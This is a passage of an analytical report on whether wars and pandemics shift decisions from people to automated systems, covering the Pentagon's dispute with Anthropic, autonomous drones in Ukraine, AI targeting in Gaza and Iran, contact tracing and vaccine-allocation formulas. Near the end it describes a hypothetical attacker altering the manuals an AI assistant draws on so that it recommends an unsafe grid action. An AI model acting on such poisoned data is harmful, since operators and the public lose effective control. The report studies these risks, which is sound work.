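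During the Pentagon's argument with Anthropic, according to the Washington Post, a senior Pentagon official asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a hypothetical nuclear missile heading for the United States. A defence official told the newspaper that Amodei had said the Pentagon could call the company and work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had already agreed to let Claude be used for missile defence. If Anthropic is right, both sides accepted automation in missile defence, where there was least time to decide, and disagreed about weapons in slower situations.

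On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and allowed six months to phase them out. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

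The June memorandum made the government's position general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or prevent the use of an AI system the armed forces rely on. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy. Crowell & Moring reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agencies can make exceptions of up to a year, including for operational needs. Urgency could therefore let the military keep a supplier whose restrictions it dislikes, which is the opposite of its effect in the weapons directive.

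The phase-out period suggests some dependence, because a government that calls a supplier a security risk and still needs months to stop using its product has probably lost part of its freedom to leave. War with Iran began the day after Trump's order, and Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) names Claude among the tools the Pentagon has used in the war.

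The dispute moved, or tried to move, a veto from a company to a government. None of this moved any decision to Claude. On the leader view, the transfer of the veto is the important one, because the reasoning that stops a firm from disabling a missile defence in wartime would also stop it from refusing an illegal order. But it is reasonable to object to leaving the veto with the firm, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company.

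### Ukraine

Jamming has given both sides in the war in Ukraine a reason to automate that has little to do with reaction time. It cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so nobody can approve the attack or call it off. The drone must then either abandon the attack or complete it without human control.

Many drones in this war carry software that takes over for the last 500 metres, according to Mother Jones. At an assumed speed of 25 metres a second, that stage lasts 20 seconds. Usually a pilot has already chosen the target and the software only keeps the drone pointed at it, so the software has much less discretion than it would if it searched for targets itself.

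In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test in which ten quadcopters, running in what he called Terminator mode, attacked whatever they recognised as a target in a selected area near Bakhmut. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* dates the test to 2024. The Ukrainian news site Главком reports in *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* that the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then began to operate on their own. The operators had no video and no way to intervene. Piloted drones sent afterwards found a few dead soldiers and a destroyed lorry.

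There is little evidence that these were the first killings by fully autonomous drones, as many headlines called them. According to Головне в Україні's *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, Kokhanovskyy was not at the test, which he said a Ukrainian unit had carried out. As 24 Канал points out in *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, nobody has published video or other direct evidence of the attack, so the claim rests on later observations from the piloted drones. Kokhanovskyy also sells drones and was speaking at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) treats the report as the most concrete confirmation so far that a machine killed on its own decision, but adds "if true".

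If the account is accurate, this was fully autonomous operation. It is not known whether anyone above the unit authorised it. Главком reports that Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack and requires a person to take part in identifying and confirming the target. The rule did not change after the test, and Kokhanovskyy said it was why nobody had used the method widely. An officer in a drone regiment that had no part in the test said his unit always kept an operator involved.

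This counts against the crisis argument. Ukraine is fighting for its survival against a larger army and, according to Kokhanovskyy, has had the technology since 2024. Nearly all the conditions that are supposed to make a society hand over control are present, yet Ukraine has kept the rule. That may soon change, since Kokhanovskyy also said that officials were discussing with defence companies whether to relax it. He would like full autonomy for the interceptors he is developing against Russian attack drones, which would be a much smaller step because they would shoot at machines rather than people.

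Keeping humans in control may also have weakened Ukraine's defence less than it seems. Anthony King of the University of Exeter told New Scientist that, ethics aside, human control is still more effective at this stage of the war. If he is right, the ministry has not yet had to choose between its rule and the country's security, so the argument that a crisis would make societies hand over control has not yet been tested in the hardest case.

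*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Forensic analysis showed that it was flying without a link to any operator and steering itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering.

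The evidence for autonomous operation is better here than in the Ukrainian test, because investigators examined the drone. It is less clear what the case shows about the decision to kill. The operators chose a kind of target, the drone missed it, and an unguided shell that fell short could have killed the same people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that the law is hard to apply to such a case because it involves identifying a person who intended a particular attack, while the operators selected a category of target. It is not publicly known who approved the use of the drone or whether Russia had changed any rule to allow it.

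Drone casualty figures do not measure how much of a war is automated. Mother Jones cites a UN report that drone strikes caused more than 80 percent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. That figure covers all kinds of drones, including some semi-autonomous ones, but a person may fly a drone by remote control and make every decision. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that public information often does not show how involved people were in a particular attack.

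### Gaza

Israel's best-known AI systems in Gaza propose targets but do not fire at them. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said later that year that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system produced 100 a day once it was switched on during the fighting of May 2021. Nobody has independently verified his figures. By his account, the increase began more than two years before the attack of 7 October 2023.

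The number of targets then rose further during the war. Mother Jones reports that the military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between that attack and the end of 2025. Of the two main systems reporters have described, the Gospel recommends buildings to target and Lavender marks people as suspected militants.

Most of what is known about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication. In April 2024 it quoted six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. One of them said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, which would be about 3,700 people if the rate applied to the whole list.

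The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described its systems as tools for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. It is well established that Israel used software to produce targets much faster than before, but the 20-second checks and the error rate are the officers' claims, which the military disputes.

Time restricts human checks less here than in air defence. At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, 100 analysts working ten hours a day could finish in 37 days. That is a long time in a war, but a missile leaves only 22 seconds. If the officers are right, Israeli commanders kept the checks short because they wanted to strike faster, not because people could not have done the work.

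By the same account, before the war the army marked only senior militants for attack in their homes, and only after lengthy checks. About two weeks into the war, it gave officers general approval to use Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind them. A person still formally approved each target, but an officer who has 20 seconds and doesn't see the evidence can catch few of the system's mistakes, so the system had much of the real control. The reports, if true, are the best example in recent wars of what the crisis argument predicts.

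### Iran

The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads American forces in the Middle East, confirmed that his forces were using several AI tools. He said the tools could do in seconds what had once taken hours or even days, and that people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot and when.

Cooper describes this as decision support, and he is the senior commander responsible for it. His statement establishes who formally decides, but not how long a person spends on each target or how often anyone rejects what the software proposes. Those two measures would show whether people are making the decisions or only signing off on them.

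The two countries claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days of the campaign, according to Hehir, who works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons. She says this was more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against the Islamic State group. Hitting 4,000 targets in four days means hitting about 42 an hour. If each target needed ten minutes of one person's attention, seven people on duty at a time could keep up. Hehir also cites a reported American ambition of 1,000 strikes in an hour, which would take 167 people at ten minutes each.

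High volume alone is therefore not evidence that people have stopped deciding, since a large military can assign hundreds of people to review strikes. But a single strike may need far more than ten minutes, because officers have to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, which may depend on what else is happening nearby. Part of Hehir's objection is that the law requires this judgement one strike at a time, so a thousand lawful strikes could together kill thousands of civilians in a day.

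One strike hit an elementary school in the city of Minab, beside an Iranian naval base. NDTV reports an estimate of 120 children killed, while Hehir puts the dead at nearly 200 children and teachers. The Pentagon opened an investigation. Some commentators have connected the strike with AI, but Hehir writes that it has been blamed mainly on human error. Nobody has established that an AI system chose the target, so the strike is not currently evidence about automation.

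Hehir reports that when the Pentagon was questioned about civilian deaths in strikes in Iraq in 2024, it answered that it could not determine whether AI had been used. Keeping control of a delegated decision requires, among other things, being able to see what is done. A military that cannot tell afterwards whether software helped to choose a target does not meet this condition, even if a person approved every strike.

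### Changes in rules and changes in volume

The cases differ in how much the machine decided and in what the war added.

| Case | Degree of automation | Who authorised it | What war changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Human approval | The crew, under existing army procedures | Far more friendly aircraft than the procedures assumed |
| Patriot and the Hornet, 2003 | Human supervision, in automatic mode | Officers, under existing army procedures | The same; later advice favoured more human control |
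| Soviet early warning, 1983 | Decision support | Soviet command | No war with the United States, and no known change of rule |
| Ukrainian test | Autonomous operation, if the account is true | A Ukrainian unit; higher approval unknown | No lasting change of rule |
| Drones that steer themselves at the end | Human approval, then autonomous operation for seconds | Military commands; in Ukraine, within the ministry's limits | Mostly volume |
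| Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia | Autonomous operation | Russian operators; higher approval unknown | Unknown |
| Target lists in Gaza | Decision support, with brief human approval reported | Israeli commanders | Volume, and reportedly the rule |
| Air campaign in Iran | Decision support, by the official account | US Central Command | Volume; no known change in who decides |

Most of these rows support a weaker claim than the crisis argument makes. War greatly increased how much work armed forces gave to software, but the rule about who decides either dated from peacetime or did not change. This fits the competition view fairly well, since armies prepare for war in peacetime and authorise much of their automation then.

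Gaza is the exception, but the evidence for it is disputed testimony. The case also points to a problem with the whole comparison, because a rise in the number of targets can have the same effect as a change in the rule. If the same number of officers have to approve ten times as many targets, each target gets a tenth of the attention, and nobody has to authorise a change in the rule. Published rules would not show this, and armies rarely release the records that would.

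Secrecy biases the evidence in both directions. Companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate what their weapons can do alone, and campaigners and journalists have a good story if the claims are true, so some weapons reported as autonomous may have had a pilot. There may also be tests that nobody has mentioned, since the Ukrainian test became public only because a manufacturer chose to talk about it.

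### The talks in Geneva

In November 2026, governments tried to agree on limits for autonomous weapons at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so any of the 128 parties can block one.

Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons fairly soon. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a treaty to ban or restrict these weapons. Khaama Press reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and that it failed.

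After a night of talks, the conference agreed on 21 November to spend two more years developing an international instrument. A group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity and pointed out that, a month earlier, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed negotiations.

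Russia worked to delay tougher limits on autonomous weapons, while Ukraine, with which it is at war, was among the states that supported or would have accepted a new protocol, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua in *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). A military threat evidently does not lead every government to favour fewer limits. Ukraine may have had practical reasons, since a treaty would bind Russia too and would restrict Ukraine little more than the limits it already observes.

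The countries that blocked the proposal include some of the most advanced makers of these weapons, so a treaty without them would not cover much of what it was meant to restrict. This counts against the restraint view but isn't decisive. Wilkinson and colleagues expect a disaster to lead to rules when leaders regard it as a shared threat, and no incident with an autonomous weapon has yet been large or clear enough for leaders to see it that way.

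The experts' latest draft also has a technical gap. It covers human control before and during the use of a weapon, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that operators lose control of a drone once an enemy jams it, so only what they did before launch can count. He wants states to accept enforceable duties for weapons they cannot observe, and companies to be liable for building them. If a treaty required only that a person be able to intervene, armies could easily comply in a test but not at a front line with jamming, unless the treaty also banned launching weapons that could lose their link.

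## Automated tracing, allocation and logistics in pandemics and wars

Health officials who traced infections or allocated vaccine during the Covid-19 pandemic usually had hours or days to decide, whereas a ship's crew facing a missile has seconds. The officials' difficulty was that thousands of new cases arrived every morning and, for months, there were far too few doses for the people who needed them. Officials who gave work to software had time to consider other options, so urgency of the kind found in air defence cannot explain their choices.

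### Contact-tracing apps

To trace contacts by hand, a health worker asks an infected person whom they have been near and then calls each of those people. *Predicting Public Uptake of Digital Contact Tracing During the COVID-19 Pandemic* gives an average of 36 contacts and about 12 hours of work for each case. At 5,000 new cases a day, that is 60,000 hours a day, or 7,500 tracers on eight-hour shifts. A government can hire more tracers, just as a commander can add operators when drones are slow. But if cases double every week, the number of tracers must too, and no ministry can keep that up for long.

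Apps were meant to trace contacts without staff. Phones with the same app exchange Bluetooth signals when they are close together, and if one user tests positive, the app warns the others. Uptake fell well short of what surveys had suggested. According to *Best Practice Guidance for Digital Contact Tracing Apps*, Singapore's TraceTogether had just over 1.1 million downloads within a month of its launch in March 2020, in a country of about 5.7 million people. *Checking Contact Tracing App Implementations with Bespoke Static Analysis* cites a privacy group's figures that 36 percent of the target population had downloaded Britain's NHS app and 49 percent had downloaded Ireland's.

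Low uptake hurts an app of this kind twice over, because both people must have it before it can detect a contact. *A methodology for evaluating digital contact tracing apps* estimates the share of risky contacts that the app traced in England as

0.69 × 0.28² × 0.80 = 0.043.

The phones detected 69 percent of risky encounters, 28 percent of the population used the app, and 80 percent of users reported obeying the quarantine rules. So the app traced about 4 percent of risky contacts. If uptake had doubled to 56 percent, it would have traced about 17 percent.

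The formula probably understates the app's effect because it assumes that users are spread evenly through the population, whereas people who install an app tend to live and work with others who do. An app that misses most contacts can evidently still be useful. Wymant and colleagues (2021), in *The Epidemiological Impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, estimated that the NHS app prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 cases by the end of 2020, depending on the method.

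England's contact-tracing app only informed people, who could ignore its alerts. A call from a human tracer created a legal duty to isolate, but an alert from the app did not, because the app did not identify its users to the government. In one week of July 2021, it sent nearly 690,000 alerts in England and Wales, and employers complained that they were running out of staff. Ministers could still see what the software was doing and change it, and the government then had it look for contacts in the two days before a positive test instead of five.

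Singapore's government later required people to check in to many public places with the app or a matching token. Most of the population then used one, but this is better evidence of compulsion than of willingness. In January 2021 the government acknowledged that the police could use the data in criminal investigations, although ministers had earlier said it was only for tracing.

### China's health codes

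In February 2020 the city of Hangzhou began giving residents a coloured code on their phones, and other Chinese cities and provinces soon did the same. In Hangzhou's first version, a green code let people move freely, a yellow code meant up to seven days at home, and a red code meant fourteen. Guards checked the codes at stations, shops and housing compounds. In March, The New York Times reported that neither the authorities nor the companies involved had explained in detail how the system classified people, and that some residents did not know why they had received a particular colour.

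Here software largely made the decisions. Local officials wrote the rules, but the system assigned the colours, and a guard who saw a red code had no reason to look into the case. People could complain to the local authorities, but by then they were usually already shut in. In this report's terms, this was close to autonomous operation with a right of appeal afterwards.

Events in Henan province in 2022 complicate this picture. In April, several rural banks froze their customers' deposits. In June, many depositors who set out to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, found that their health codes had turned red, though they had not been near an outbreak. The city's disciplinary authorities later said that local officials had ordered red codes for 1,317 depositors, and punished five people.

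Officials overrode the software's rule for their own purposes, so the software had not taken control from anyone. The leader view fits Henan better than the crisis argument does. Stopping 1,317 travellers by ordinary means would have taken many police officers, each of whom would have known what the order was for. The codes let a few officials do it by changing a database, while guards across the city enforced the change without knowing the reason. This is the kind of power Forethought expects from automation, although the system was far less advanced than the AI in its scenarios. The scheme was also easy to discover, since depositors could compare their codes and post them online.

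### Israel's phone tracking

Israel traced the contacts of infected people with a tool that its security service, the Shin Bet, had developed to fight terrorism. The service matched the locations of their phones against those of other phones nearby (Lincoln Daily News, 2021). People it identified as contacts received text messages ordering them into quarantine, and some received these orders in error, according to an NPR report carried by WUNC (2021).

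The quarantine message was legally binding. Under a law that took effect in July 2020, people could appeal but had to stay isolated while they waited for a decision, as Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) explains. The software in effect decided first, and a person might correct it later. It is unclear how carefully health officials checked the matches before the messages went out, but those wrongly treated as close contacts included people on different floors of the same building. A phone call would often have caught such mistakes.

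Estimates of the tool's accuracy differ. After the first month, the Israeli authorities reported that it had identified 36.8 percent of known cases and had a false-positive rate of 5 percent. A year later, Supreme Court judges noted that about 40 percent of the messages had proved unjustified when examined. The two error rates may be compatible if the first is a share of people who were not contacts and the second is a share of messages sent. Suppose the tool examined 1,000 phones, of which 70 belonged to real contacts. If it flagged all 70 and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the other 930, it would send about 117 messages, and about 47 of them, or 40 percent, would be wrong. These numbers are invented, and the authorities may have meant something else by a false positive. But the example shows how a ministry could honestly describe a system as 95 percent accurate even if 40 percent of the people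 confined because of it were not real contacts.

Judges and legislators restricted the tracking several times:

- *April 2020.* The Supreme Court ruled that the government could not continue without temporary legislation. Versa, which publishes translations of Israeli rulings, gives two reasons why the court thought the violation of privacy especially severe: the state's own security service was tracking its citizens, and the method was coercive and not fully transparent.
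- *June and July 2020.* The tracking stopped in June. In July, as infections rose again, parliament passed a law that allowed it for up to 21 days at a time.
- *March 2021.* By six votes to one, the court barred the government from giving the service unlimited authorisation, according to Israel's mission in Geneva's *The legality of using surveillance technology*. From 14 March, the service could track only the contacts of infected people who would not cooperate with human investigators. Later that month a parliamentary committee voted against continued use, as Pearl Cohen's *Israeli High Court Orders Govt to Minimize Cellular Network Based Tracking* reports.

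The government brought the tracking back for a few days at the end of 2021, when the Omicron variant appeared.

The 21-day limit did little by itself, because the government renewed its authorisation almost automatically. Verfassungsblog also argues that having the tool weakened the government's motive to develop alternatives, even though the law required it to develop a civilian one. This dependence, which the crisis argument predicts, appeared within a year. Yet the court was able to end the tool's routine use, partly because Israel had by then hired more human tracers and vaccinated much of its population. The judges could point to a working alternative, which they would not have had in April 2020.

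### Dividing vaccine among the American states

When the first vaccines arrived in December 2020, the US government used Tiberius, a platform built by the data company Palantir, to divide a small weekly supply among 64 states, territories and large cities. According to VentureBeat's *COVID-19 vaccine distribution algorithms may cement health care inequalities*, manufacturers reported their supply each Thursday and Tiberius ran its calculation each Friday.

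Each jurisdiction's share of doses was proportional to its adult population. If 3 million doses were available, a state with 2 percent of the country's adults would receive 60,000. The health secretary, Alex Azar, approved this rule on 6 November 2020 after officials had considered other approaches, according to the Department of Defense. The states then decided which hospitals and clinics got their doses, and could choose to use Tiberius for planning. In the Department of Defense's *Tiberius Platform Aids COVID-19 Logistics, Delivery*, a health official promised that the federal government would deliver the doses where the states chose.

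Tiberius therefore calculated shares using a rule that an official with a spreadsheet could have applied in a few minutes. People made the important choices. A cabinet member openly made the most contestable one, which was to base shares on the number of adults rather than, say, deaths or people over 75.

Even so, state officials complained that they could not see how it worked. San Jose Inside's *Where do coronavirus vaccine doses go and who gets them*, which carries a New York Times report, describes states that received fewer doses than they expected or found orders cancelled without notice. The health department answered that 99.9 percent of state orders had arrived on schedule. Human error caused part of the trouble. General Gustave Perna, who ran the distribution, apologised in December 2020 for giving states forecasts based on doses that were not yet ready for release. But without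 seeing the inputs, a state official who got fewer doses than promised could not easily tell a human mistake from a software fault or a change of rule, even if the arithmetic was simple.

States also worked around the formula. Oklahoma found that a federal formula had overestimated how many doses nursing homes needed, so it gave doses intended for the homes to other older residents. Tennessee sent extra doses to 35 counties that the virus had hit hardest, and its team planned deliveries on a paper map with sticky notes. This took effort in the middle of a pandemic, but it kept the decisions with people who could explain them.

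### Stanford's vaccine list

Stanford Medicine, a hospital system in California, expected about 5,000 doses for its first wave of staff vaccinations in December 2020. Its roughly 1,300 residents and fellows, who are doctors in training, were treating Covid-19 patients and being asked to volunteer for intensive care. Only seven of them were on the list for the first wave, which included some senior doctors who were working from home.

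Stanford had built a formula that gave each employee a score between 0 and 3.48. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm* (2020) reports that the score depended on age, the prevalence of Covid-19 and state health guidelines. Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* adds that employees earned points for being 65 or older or 25 or younger, and that jobs and departments earned points based on the amount of Covid-19 that testing had found in them. Every part was defensible, since older people are more likely to die and staff in a badly affected department are more likely to catch the virus.

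The formula did not fit residents' circumstances. Most residents are in their late twenties or early thirties, so they earned no points for being young or old. They also rotate between units, which left them with no assigned location and so no priority for working in a dangerous one, as a resident explained in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation* (2020). A senior doctor kept the points for his department even if he now saw its patients by video.

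Invented scores show how these faults combine. Suppose everybody gets 1 point under the state guidelines. A 68-year-old specialist who is at home gets another 1 for age and 0.6 for his department, for a total of 2.6, while a 29-year-old resident stays at 1. Adding the resident's missing location, the intensive care unit, gives her another 1.2 points, but her total of 2.2 is still below his. Fixing the data would not have been enough, because the formula also gave too much weight to age. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, trace this to a choice of goal. A formula meant to prevent deaths gives more weight to age than one meant to prevent infections, which gives more weight to exposure.

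Scarcity made the error much worse, because the ranking would have looked reasonable with twice the supply. According to a department head quoted by the Stanford Daily, the formula placed most residents and fellows within the first 10,000 doses, but leaders had not realised that almost none would be among the first 5,000, the cut-off that applied.

Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist, told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have revealed the problem with a simple test, by asking staff to enter their details and checking who ranked highest. Karen Hao, who investigated the case for MIT Technology Review, pointed out in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that no residents helped design the scheme, and that staff had no way to give feedback once it was in use. She also said that researchers disputed whether such a basic set of rules counted as an algorithm.

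Accounts differ on how the list became final. The chief residents wrote that, as they understood it, leaders had learned of the error on Tuesday 15 December and decided not to revise the list before releasing it on Thursday. The hospital's chief medical officer, Niraj Sehgal, declined to say whether leaders had known about an error in the formula. He said the initial lists had been meant for review, but "became published and interpreted as final".

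Nobody had authorised the software to choose, whether Sehgal or the residents are right. If Sehgal is right, Stanford is an unusually clear example of control passing to a rule without anyone intending it. The formula was meant to support the decision, but it became the decision because a draft went out before the planned review, and each recipient could assume that somebody else had checked it. If the residents are right, leaders had a chance to use their own judgement but let the formula stand, which is closer to human approval by people who did not want to reopen the question.

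Staff quickly took the decision back from the formula. The head of surgery, Mary Hawn, told colleagues on the list to bring a resident who was seeing patients to be vaccinated in their place, according to Route Fifty's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020). More than a hundred residents protested on Friday morning. By Monday night Stanford had vaccinated over 600 residents and fellows and replaced the formula with lists of the highest-risk staff, which it got by emailing department heads.

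Stanford could have allocated vaccines without a formula. The University of California, San Francisco's medical centre faced the same shortage and gathered doctors, administrators and ethicists to set priorities. Just over half of the first 896 people it vaccinated were nurses and residents. Kaiser Permanente, with 21 medical centres in the region, said it never considered an algorithm. A formula could also work well. Providence, a health system, asked its more than 200,000 employees and contractors what work they did and where, and scored them on their answers. By early 2021 it had fully vaccinated 75,000 workers, and the process seems to have been smoother than Stanford's. Providence used current information about exposure, while Stanford relied partly on records that the pandemic had made out of date.

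### Military supply and disaster relief

In the autumn of 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the United States was moving a very large force to Saudi Arabia. A plan for such a deployment lists each unit's origin, destination and dates, and the entries depend on each other. For example, sending a tank battalion a week earlier may take ships away from a field hospital. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a planning tool called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) and rushed the prototype into service.

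With DART, a planner could change an entry, simulate the result and see whether the ships and aircraft could carry out the plan. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence* that it handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time, and produced plans in hours that would have taken weeks by older methods. DARPA said that this one application more than paid back 30 years of its spending on AI. DARPA was judging a project it had sponsored, but military planners kept the tool after the war.

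DART meets the first two conditions of the crisis argument, harmful delay and too few planners to cope, and an emergency clearly brought its use forward. But officers still decided who would go and when, and the tool probably increased their control by giving them time to compare more plans than before.

Newer systems do more of the planning. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit gave Scale AI a prototype contract for Thunderforge, in which AI agents help staff draft campaign plans, test them in simulations and allocate resources across a whole region. Scale said the agents would work under human oversight. Another American company, Rune Technologies, raised money in 2025 for software that forecasts what units will need and suggests how to supply them, even on an offline laptop. As the companies describe them, both systems are decision support. Neither description includes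 how often officers reject a suggestion, which would be better evidence of human control than a promise of oversight.

In disaster relief, the UN World Food Programme has for years used optimisation software to work out which foods to buy and how to route them, and in 2025 it adopted a strategy for using AI more widely. Some relief funds agree on triggers in advance, so that money goes out when a flood or storm forecast passes a threshold. With such triggers, officials delegate before the emergency, as Eisenhower did, but a false alarm costs money instead of starting a war, and people who prepared for a flood that never came usually have some use for the supplies.

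### Automation in firms

Companies also automate in pandemics, which might seem to support the crisis argument. In *Pandemics and Automation* (2021), International Monetary Fund economists Tahsin Saadi Sedik and Jiae Yoo studied data on industrial robots and earlier outbreaks such as SARS and Ebola. They found that pandemics accelerated robot adoption, especially where the outbreak was severe and came with a deep recession. Inequality also rose more afterwards in countries with more robots.

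The link with recessions makes the cause hard to identify. Firms may replace workers because infection makes it risky for people to work side by side, or because a recession is a convenient time to reorganise. The outbreaks were also far smaller than Covid-19. In 2020, companies worldwide installed about as many industrial robots as the year before. Installations rose by about 31 percent in 2021, according to the International Federation of Robotics, though part of that rise came from postponed orders.

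Even if pandemics do speed up automation, a robot that welds car doors gains no authority, because a manager designed its job and can still decide how many doors to make. By contrast, Stanford's formula replaced nobody, but for a few days it determined who would be vaccinated. Some software does both, replacing a dispatcher and choosing which hospital a lorry serves first. Robot sales and investment surveys cannot distinguish these cases, so Sedik and Yoo's result supports the claim that pandemics lead to workers being replaced, but provides very little evidence about who makes decisions.

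### Whether supply is the easier route to lost control

A government that wanted to let machines kill would meet objections, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows. Few people would protest about a forecasting tool for spare parts, and the survey by Jungherr and colleagues suggests that the public would object least to such uses. Supply decisions can limit what leaders can do later, even though each one is small and looks technical, because a general can attack only where somebody has already sent fuel.

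Small errors can also build up into shortages that no official chose. Suppose two hospitals each need 100 boxes of gloves a week and only 160 are available. In the first week a late lorry leaves the second hospital with 60 boxes while the first gets 100, and both use all they receive. If software estimates need from the previous week's use, it will send the same amounts again. After ten weeks the second hospital will have received 200 fewer boxes than under an equal split.

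A similar drift can turn a tool that helps officials manage services into one that also restricts who receives them. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) compared thirty government uses of AI and distinguished systems that support people from systems that control them. Control was the more common purpose in the federal government, while the two purposes often mixed in state welfare and public health programmes. Dedyaev chose the cases to find patterns, so they cannot show how common such mixing is, and they do not isolate the effect of an emergency.

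There is also a strong case against this worry. Supply systems record quantities, places and times, so an auditor can rerun the calculation with a different rule and see who would have gained. In the glove example, an auditor could find the error in an afternoon by comparing what each hospital requested with what it received, and a manager could correct the next delivery. By contrast, nobody can undo an interceptor's strike on the wrong aircraft. On this view, governments should most want to automate logistics, because they can find and correct the mistakes.

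The pandemic cases partly support this. Stanford dropped its formula within days, and England changed its app's rule within weeks of the surge in alerts. But Israel's courts and parliament needed a year to end the routine use of phone tracking, whose details had been secret. Correction seems to depend on whether the people affected can see the result and have enough standing to make someone change it. Stanford's residents could count their names on a list, and the hospital could not run without them. A patient in an undercounted district might never learn that a formula had sent her clinic too few doses. The size of Stanford's error also helped, because seven places for 1,300 doctors was obviously too few. If the list had included 400 of them, the hospital might have kept the formula, even though many would still have been passed over unfairly.

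Some of these decisions are also harder to reverse than they look. Nobody can take back a vaccine dose or fourteen days of quarantine, and a ship sent to the wrong port may be weeks away when the troops need its cargo.

There is even less room to correct errors in electricity, water and transport networks, which have to keep running while people look for the fault. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 226 sources on AI in critical infrastructure and asked who or what controls the outcome when a system is compromised or under stress. They conclude that operators who have authority on paper may not have effective control during an incident. Operators may trust a wrong recommendation, or the system may act before anyone can approve the action. The system may also pursue its stated objective in conditions its designers did not expect.

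Their main example is a hypothetical electricity company whose AI assistant draws on manuals and maintenance records that an attacker has altered. The assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks like normal procedure. A tired operator, facing many alarms with little information, accepts it, and other automated tools then reuse the same altered data. The operator is in charge throughout and approves the action, but the attacker has largely determined the result. Control lost by an official can therefore pass to an enemy instead of a machine or a president, a third possibility that the crisis argument tends to leave out.

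Thapa and colleagues synthesize other people's work, and they warn that their counts of sources do not show how often such failures happen. Only 40 of the sources bear on who holds control, and there is even less evidence on failures that spread from one network to another. Their most useful proposal is to measure the time from the first unsafe behaviour to confirmed containment, rather than how accurately a company detects a fault. This includes the minutes staff spend interpreting the alarm and finding somebody with authority to act. If the residents' account is right, that interval at Stanford was at least three days, counted from the Tuesday when leaders reportedly found the error. A hospital could survive that delay, but a grid operator may have only minutes before a bad switching decision affects its neighbours.

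## Whether automated control is withdrawn after the emergency or a failure

Stanford dropped its vaccine formula within days, while Israel took a year to end the routine use of phone tracking. In England in 2020, ministers abandoned an exam-grading algorithm four days after pupils saw their results, but the health service still uses a data platform that began that year with an emergency contract worth £1.

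### The exam algorithm

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams. Pupils still needed grades, especially those applying to university with A-levels, the exams English pupils usually take at 18. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had told Ofqual to keep the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years, and the teachers' grades were too generous for that. Ofqual therefore built a model that, for large classes, used the ranking and ignored the grades.

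The model began with the school's past results in the subject and adjusted them for how well this year's pupils had done in earlier exams. The share of a class that would get a particular grade was

P = C + r(q − p).

C is the share of the school's past pupils who got that grade, q is the share predicted from earlier exams for this year's pupils, p is the share predicted in the same way for past pupils, and r is the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results Ofqual had. Suppose 10 percent of a school's past pupils in history got an A, while the predictions were 12 percent for them and 15 percent for the current class. If Ofqual had earlier results for 80 percent of the class, the share of As would be 10 + 0.8 × (15 − 12) = 12.4 percent, or about three pupils in a class of 25, selected by the teachers' ranking.

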